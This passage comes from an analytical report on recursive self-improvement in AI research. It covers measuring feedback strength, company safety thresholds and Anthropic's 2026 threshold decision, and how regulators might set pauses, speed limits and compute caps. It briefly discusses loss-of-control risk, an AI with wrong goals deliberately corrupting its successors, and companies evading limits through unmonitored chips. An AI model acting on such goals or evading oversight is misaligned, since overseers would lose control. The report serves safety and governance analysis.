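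### Measurements that could separate the cases

Records of what goes into the research would help more than better benchmarks in noticing the crossing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could collect. Several would help to separate feedback from growth in outside inputs.

| Measurement | Who could collect or estimate it | Use in estimating feedback |
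|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Companies; outside groups, from public sources | Separates hiring from gains due to AI |
| Division of compute among uses | Companies; governments, in confidence; outside groups | Shows whether experiments grew along with AI labour |
| Capital's share of research spending | Companies; governments, in confidence | Shows whether spending is moving from staff to chips |
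| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with time-tracking software | Shows which work still needs people |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Companies | Tests how much research AI can do |

Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively straightforward for companies and the randomised comparisons much harder. They warn that no single measurement tracks automation perfectly. Headcount could stay flat, for instance, because AI has replaced new hires or because the company has run short of money. If companies won't reveal their own figures, governments could publish industry-wide totals, but these could hide a crossing at one company.

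Cunningham and colleagues would combine such records by taking a spending-weighted average of the growth rates of staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. An analyst could then subtract the part due to more people and chips from this average and compare the rest with software growth. Companies don't yet publish the necessary spending figures, and no standard price index covers both wages and chip prices, which move in opposite directions.

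Experiments could avoid some of these problems by varying labour and chips directly. A company could combine METR's comparison of AI models with Ho and Whitfill's proposed trial of compute budgets. It would randomly assign each research team an older or newer model and an ordinary or doubled compute budget. Comparing the two models on the same budget would show how much the better AI adds to research when chips are fixed. If the newer model raised output by 10 percent on the ordinary budget and 30 percent on the doubled one, a shortage of chips would be limiting much of its benefit.

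A trial lasting a few weeks would help measure the research response, a, but could not show how quickly ideas run out. To measure that, a company would have to keep one research programme on the same staff and chips for a year or more, replace only its AI models, and record whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the last. The programme would also have to be isolated from discoveries elsewhere in the company, since those are an outside input too. The company would give up compute and recent ideas for a long time. Even then, if r were 1.1 or 0.9, the pace after a year would have changed by only about 11 percent.

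## What do existing thresholds use in place of the crossing level?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that calls for stronger safeguards once AI automates enough of AI research. The policies define "enough" by a level of automation or a speed of progress, whichever comes first, and not by feedback strength. A company could meet some of these thresholds while its feedback strength is below one, and its feedback strength could exceed one before it meets any of them. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold, which is the only real test so far of how such a rule works.

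### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. One is a level of automation at which Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

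The other is a speed of progress, with three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
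- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling applies to all progress in AI capabilities, including the part that comes from more compute. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress at the old rate.

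If r is 1 and outside inputs keep growing steadily, a feedback strength of 0.67 is enough to make software progress three times as fast as it would be without feedback. The condition about greater acceleration brings the threshold closer to the crossing, because it excludes a company whose pace has doubled and then levelled off. But progress can keep accelerating with a feedback strength below one while AI takes over more of the research. If feedback strength rose from 0.67 to 0.75, software progress would eventually be four times as fast as without feedback, but it would still slow down if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

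The threshold can also be reached too late. Suppose r is 1.5 and the research response, a, is 0.75, so feedback strength is about 1.1 while people still do some of the research. With fixed chips and staff and no duplicated effort, the pace of software progress doubles only after 12 doublings of efficiency, which takes more than five years if efficiency initially triples each year. Until then, the company would meet neither of Anthropic's conditions unless it counted a doubling it expected years ahead, and the policy doesn't limit how far ahead that doubling can be.

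### What Anthropic would have to do

Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to pause or slow down. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

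Anthropic has a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. One is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that no insider with full access, not even the chief executive, could use its AI to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic does promise to delay development in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither condition would apply to a company with close rivals if at least one of them lacked strong safety measures.

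Anthropic's original 2023 policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

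### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. AI reaches the "High" level when its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. This level measures help to researchers, not the speed of research. If the assistants doubled the company's research labour, research on the same chips would be about 46 percent faster, using Redwood Research's weights for labour and compute.

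OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist or a large increase in the speed of progress. To meet the speed condition, OpenAI would have to achieve a generation's worth of improvement, such as from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Three months at that pace would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speed a lagging one.

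AI progress can run at five times its earlier pace even with feedback strength below one. Suppose compute and software contributed equally to progress before, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software progress then has to be nine times as fast as before, which corresponds to a feedback strength of about 0.89 if r is 1.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates speed from automation. Its acceleration level requires AI to have made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, but the framework gives no figure for "substantially". Its automation level requires AI to be able to do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost.

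| Company and version | Level of automation | Speed of progress | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers | Twice the pace without AI, observed or expected, and likely to accelerate further | Stronger security, logging, alignment tests and reviewed risk reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| OpenAI ("Critical"), April 2025 | A superhuman research scientist agent | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
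| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Substantially faster than in the past | Stronger protection of model weights, and a safety case before wide use |

OpenAI's policy has the strongest consequence, but the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The automation levels don't mark the crossing either, because a company could reach full automation while its progress slowed if its r were below one, or pass the crossing while people still did much of the research if its r were high.

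### A definition that kept changing

Anthropic has had more trouble with its AI research threshold than the wording suggests. It added the threshold in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into one for the ability to automate entry-level research and another for the ability to speed up progress dramatically. In February 2026, Anthropic still said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed even the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

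The rewritten policy of February 2026 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the output from each researcher. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. This made the threshold much harder to reach, because Cotra estimates that the overall pace doubles only when AI multiplies the output of research labour by four to nine.

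The July version excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in other inputs. For example, if growth in chips and staff halves while feedback strength rises from zero to 0.5, software improves at the same pace as before, even though it would improve only half as fast without AI. Anthropic decided not to count such cases because the pace might stay constant. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and said that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

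That purpose is close to detecting when feedback passes one. Anthropic's test is easier to apply, but its result depends on the growth of outside inputs as well as on feedback. In the example, AI research could be halfway to the crossing with no change in speed.

### What METR found missing in the first risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not support it.

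Among other objections, METR argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before research was fully automated. Showing that AI can't yet replace every researcher doesn't show that progress is still slow enough to be safe. Anthropic later made a similar point in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that progress could accelerate and compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because each person could direct far more work.

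METR also found a missing survey response that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covered its models as of July 15, a week after the new wording took effect. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the definitions, once simple statements, had become much more detailed.

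Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026), so it did not consider the threshold met. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development in general.

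METR had access to the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the episode, reports that METR calculated that Anthropic's private numbers implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not.

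No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate from Anthropic's capability index, for the year to October 2026, had a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even a precise measurement would not settle whether the other conditions were met. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the initial speed-up in 2025, but it thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. Whether this makes the doubling "substantially attributable" to AI is a matter of interpretation.

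The baseline is uncertain too. If a one-off gain from reasoning training explains part of the speed-up, as nostalgebraist suspects, progress would have sped up even without AI's help. The same measured pace would then be less than twice the baseline.

By November the case that Anthropic had crossed the threshold was stronger, because METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

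### Anthropic meets its threshold by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so its view of the threshold appeared in a series of securities filings. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added that this had happened before and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

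Eight days later Anthropic filed another amendment and announced that it had met the threshold. The decision reflected Anthropic's expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not its observations of existing models. The amendment also removed a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

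In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. This statement and the filing can both be true, because the filing concerns the company's expected rate of progress rather than a single model.

Allowing expectations to count is useful because benchmark scores for a new model reflect research the company did months earlier. A rule based on those scores alone may not apply until after the acceleration it was meant to detect. Anthropic's admission that it missed one acceleration is a good argument for acting on forecasts.

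But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment. For the August report, METR could recalculate the speed-up from Anthropic's numbers and publish its disagreement. The public can't check the November decision this way, even though it was the more cautious one.

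The episode shows that a threshold can include a number and still depend mostly on judgement. Anthropic decided what counted as normal progress, how much of the change AI had caused and whether the trend would continue. It had also rewritten the definition twice since adopting it that February. These judgements and revisions may all have been reasonable, but they let the company that the rule would constrain decide when it applied. A government could assign those decisions to someone else, though it would still need access to the company's data.

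The consequences of meeting the threshold are also uncertain, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under its policy, some obligations, including full external review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. A decision based on future models doesn't make any existing model highly capable. Anthropic's promise to delay development also covers models it will "imminently develop", but only if it has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards.

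### Limits on speed in US proposals

Company policies have already influenced the law. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic thinks the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would be for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate.

Of the proposals in the US Congress in late 2026, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the pace of progress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that this discussion draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Officials could apply such a limit whether feedback strength is 0.7 or 1.1, so they would not have to locate the crossing level first. They would have to measure the speed of progress, which took METR eleven weeks at a single company that had invited it in.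 Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If progress were twice as fast as before, AI companies would make what used to be three years' worth of progress in that time.

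## Where should a trigger be set when the level is this uncertain?

A regulator who doesn't know the capability level at which feedback becomes self-sustaining can still choose a trigger by comparing two possible mistakes. The regulator could stop AI development needlessly, when feedback strength would have stayed below 1, or too late, after it has passed 1. An earlier trigger makes the first mistake more likely and the second less likely, so the best setting depends on how bad each would be.

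### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that feedback has already passed one, F the cost of a needless stop and M the cost of a late one. If the regulator stops development now, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the stop is needless only if feedback is still below one. If development continues, the expected cost is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

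p > F ÷ (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the regulator's tolerance, the highest chance of already having crossed the level that the regulator should accept before ordering a stop. If stopping too early and stopping too late are equally bad, the tolerance is 50 percent. If stopping too late is nine times as bad, the tolerance is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the tolerance is 1 percent.

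The rule leaves out two considerations. Some stops would be early rather than needless, because feedback would have passed 1 a few months later. The loss from an early stop is smaller than F, which is a reason for a lower tolerance. But a regulator who waits another month may learn something about the returns parameter, r, which is a reason for a higher tolerance.

### Where each tolerance puts the trigger

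Combining the rule with a distribution of r gives the research response, a, at which to act. The next table illustrates this. Its second row uses the distribution fitted to Tadepalli's efficiency returns, the same one used for the earlier table of draws. The other rows keep the same spread but move the centre.

| Central estimate of r | Act at, with 50% tolerance | With 10% tolerance | With 1% tolerance |
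|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess engine) | Never | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 1.2 (Forethought's median) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 1.89 (language models, from papers) | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Lowering the tolerance from 50 percent to 1 percent divides the trigger level by 2.8, whatever the central estimate. Replacing the lowest estimate of r in the table with the highest divides it by only 2.3, and moving from Tadepalli's estimate to Forethought's barely changes it. Regulators could therefore differ more over the trigger level because they disagree about how harmful it would be to stop too late than because they disagree about r.

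At low tolerances, the trigger also depends on the shape of the distribution, because the probability of very high values of r affects the result. Forethought's own distribution puts the trigger for a 10 percent tolerance at 0.35 instead of 0.47.

If the research response is 0.56, as Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies, then under Tadepalli's distribution a regulator with a 10 percent tolerance should have acted by May 2026, but one with a 50 percent tolerance should not have. If the response is 0.18, as Redwood Research's estimate implies, even a regulator with a 1 percent tolerance should not have acted by then.

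### What would each mistake cost?

People who disagree about triggers often disagree about F and M. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates a much smaller loss. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so Parrack thinks it might lose little or no speed overall by slowing down.

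Stopping too late could allow rapid self-improvement, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why that could be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single AI with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

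*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, developing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the company does safety research first and then resumes development, the chance falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

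Gan doesn't convert risk into lost services, but the rule needs a common unit. If a loss of control were only as bad as losing all five years of services, F would be 13, M would be 67 and the tolerance would be about 16 percent. Most people would consider an irreversible catastrophe much worse, which would lower the tolerance. But someone who put the full-speed risk at 10 percent and thought a stop would halve it would get 72 percent from the same calculation.

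There is no accepted way to settle these numbers. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement.

### Acting at a level

The main advantage of a level trigger is that it can require action before acceleration begins. A company can also test each new model against it before using the model in research. Amodei favours a rule of this general type, under which the government could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

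A stated level also gives rival companies something to agree on. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic wants companies in several countries to be able to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others have stopped.

But the crossing level can differ between companies with different amounts of compute, and in Tadepalli's model no particular level of automation marks it.

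New research methods can also change the level at which feedback becomes self-sustaining. If r is 2.4 and experiments have half the weight in research, feedback passes one at 83 percent automation. If a better way of testing ideas reduced the weight of experiments to 40 percent, feedback would pass one at 69 percent. A trigger set at 75 percent would then come too late, even though nobody had released a more capable model.

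### Acting at a speed

A rate trigger avoids these problems because it doesn't require anyone to know r or a. It also covers fast progress that isn't self-sustaining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the most formal case for limiting speed. In its model, people learn about a technology both by scaling it up, which may do irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, but it may also care too little about harm to others or gain too much from success.

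Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which changes as new information arrives. The regulator works out how quickly it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, using only the information it has, and forbids anything faster. A company can still go slower, and if it does despite its bias towards expansion, society is at least as well off.

They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the biased preferences they consider. It is also the only such rule the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. However, the model has one company instead of several rivals and assumes the regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the limit.

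Measuring the speed of AI progress takes time, and the delay matters more if progress is accelerating. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, r is 1.4, nobody duplicates effort and software efficiency originally tripled each year. The pace of progress would then take about six months to go from double its original level to triple. If confirming the doubling took thirteen months, as long as the delay before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, the pace would be about six times its original level before anyone acted. If it took eleven weeks, the time METR spent inside Anthropic, the pace would be about 2.3 times its original level.

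Supporters of a speed limit don't agree on the speed either. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which collects reactions to an open letter by AI company employees, quotes one person who has no idea how to measure such a limit. Dean W. Ball, who signed the letter, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. A trigger set at twice the historical pace would therefore be far too strict for some supporters of a limit.

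### How large should the margin be?

A regulator can use both kinds of trigger and set each one early. Forethought thinks a threefold acceleration of software progress could be extremely dangerous, so it recommends a pause at twofold. Its level trigger leaves a similar margin, applying when AI can do enough research tasks that a threefold acceleration might soon be possible.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected. Westover is criticising rules that stop a company only when auditors reject its safety argument, but the same objection applies to a trigger set at the level where feedback becomes self-sustaining.

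The margin has to allow for the time between the trigger and the stop. A trigger set at a 10 percent chance of having crossed the threshold fires at 53 percent automation, treating the automated share as equal to a. At Tadepalli's central values, better software alone reduces the share of research that only people can do by about 44 percent in six months. If the stop takes six months to arrange, AI's share will have reached about 74 percent and the chance of having crossed will be about 30 percent. To keep that chance at 10 percent when the stop takes effect, the trigger would have to fire when AI does about 16 percent of the research.

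Safety work takes time too. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows. Even if the company used all its compute for safety research, reducing the danger enough would take about 17 of the 30 months it has for all development before the deadline. A pause that begins after the danger has exceeded the limit can't undo the risk people have already taken.

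A very early trigger is easier to justify if it requires something less drastic than a stop. The decision rule applies to each response separately, so a response with a small F should have a low tolerance. Closer measurement is the obvious candidate. Burtsev argues that finding out whether feedback has passed 1 requires estimates of both the gains from AI and the rising difficulty of research over several development cycles. Three cycles of three months each would take nine months, so measurement has to start well before anyone expects to need the answer.

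In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes starting with regular, externally audited reports on how AI companies use their compute. These reports would show how much compute goes to research, safety and customers, and would provide some of the data needed to estimate feedback. They would also be far less burdensome than a pause.

### What should happen when the trigger fires?

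Ord lists possible restrictions on self-improvement: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability increases, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. Monitoring could begin at a low level of automation, and a pause at a much higher one.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines limits on inputs with measurements of capability. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. The government would adjust these minimums using a capability measure such as the ECI. It could start with a rough limit and correct it, so a mistake about the level would matter less than with a single trigger.

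Another of their options would make companies wait, perhaps nine months after training ends, before using a model for AI research. Amodei proposes a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic will test a 14-day period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this period could grow.

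A waiting period doesn't depend on the crossing level. It sets a minimum length for each round of feedback that passes through a new model, so a 90-day wait allows at most about four such rounds a year. Progress can still accelerate if the gain from each round grows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks.

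### Capping efficiency

Tadepalli proposes restricting the strength of the feedback. In this model, acceleration can sustain itself only if efficiency returns exceed one, however fast AI learns new tasks. A cap of one doubling of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research would therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration. The central estimate of returns is 1.07, so the cap would lower them by only about 6 percent. If research staff kept growing at its recent rate, AI efficiency could still grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

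The small size of that cut depends on an uncertain estimate. The returns are 2.52 at the top of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval, where the cap would have to reduce them by 60 percent, and 0.45 at the bottom, where the cap would change nothing.

The cap would be very hard to enforce. Estimates of how fast efficiency is growing differ by a factor of ten, so no regulator could tell whether a company had slowed that growth by 6 percent. An efficiency gain may also be only an idea or a few lines of code. Researchers can't unlearn it once they have found it, so the company would somehow have to prove that it wasn't using it.

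In this model, better work on an existing task also counts as an efficiency gain, so the regulator would have to limit quality improvements as well as cost reductions, and customers would get less of both. Lifland also points out that a company can evade almost any limit on research inputs by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips, and efficiency gains would let those chips do more.

Compute is easier to measure than research progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute away from capability research, with independent auditors checking how companies use it. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But under the Jones law, cutting research effort by a constant factor slows progress without changing whether it accelerates. They expect a year to be too short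 to prevent the worst outcomes and want governments to use the time to set up more lasting rules.

### Is it too early for any trigger?

The uncertainty can also be a reason not to set a trigger yet. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a version of this argument against a complete pause. Nobody can time a pause precisely, and one that came too early would stop AI when extra time wasn't very useful and keep people from learning when the critical period was likely to begin. The essay argues for slowing down within that period instead.

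This is a good reason to count lost learning as part of F, but it doesn't justify waiting for certainty. Under the decision rule, a regulator should wait until the crossing is certain only if stopping late does no harm.

More uncertainty about r also calls for an earlier trigger when the tolerance is below 50 percent. With a median r of 1.07 and a 10 percent tolerance, the trigger fires when a reaches 0.53. If researchers halved the spread of the distribution without moving its centre, the trigger could be set at 0.71. Better measurement would therefore let AI development continue for longer at the same level of risk, which gives AI companies a reason to supply the data.

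*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, and that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice. Leicht still wants people to develop workable rules now, because policymakers will otherwise rush to adopt flawed ones. Westover goes further, arguing that security failures and other incidents at AI companies already show that development at full speed isn't safe.

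Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that not knowing the level is a reason to stop altogether. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough. In terms of the decision rule, this means M is so much larger than F that the tolerance is close to zero. His conclusion follows if the companies can stop without losing much, which Amodei denies.

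Whether a stop is possible depends partly on rivals, and uncertainty may make them more willing to agree to one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. When both are confident it can be built and don't fear a catastrophe enough to hold back, the trailing country becomes desperate and the leader becomes overconfident. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither can be sure there is a race to win.
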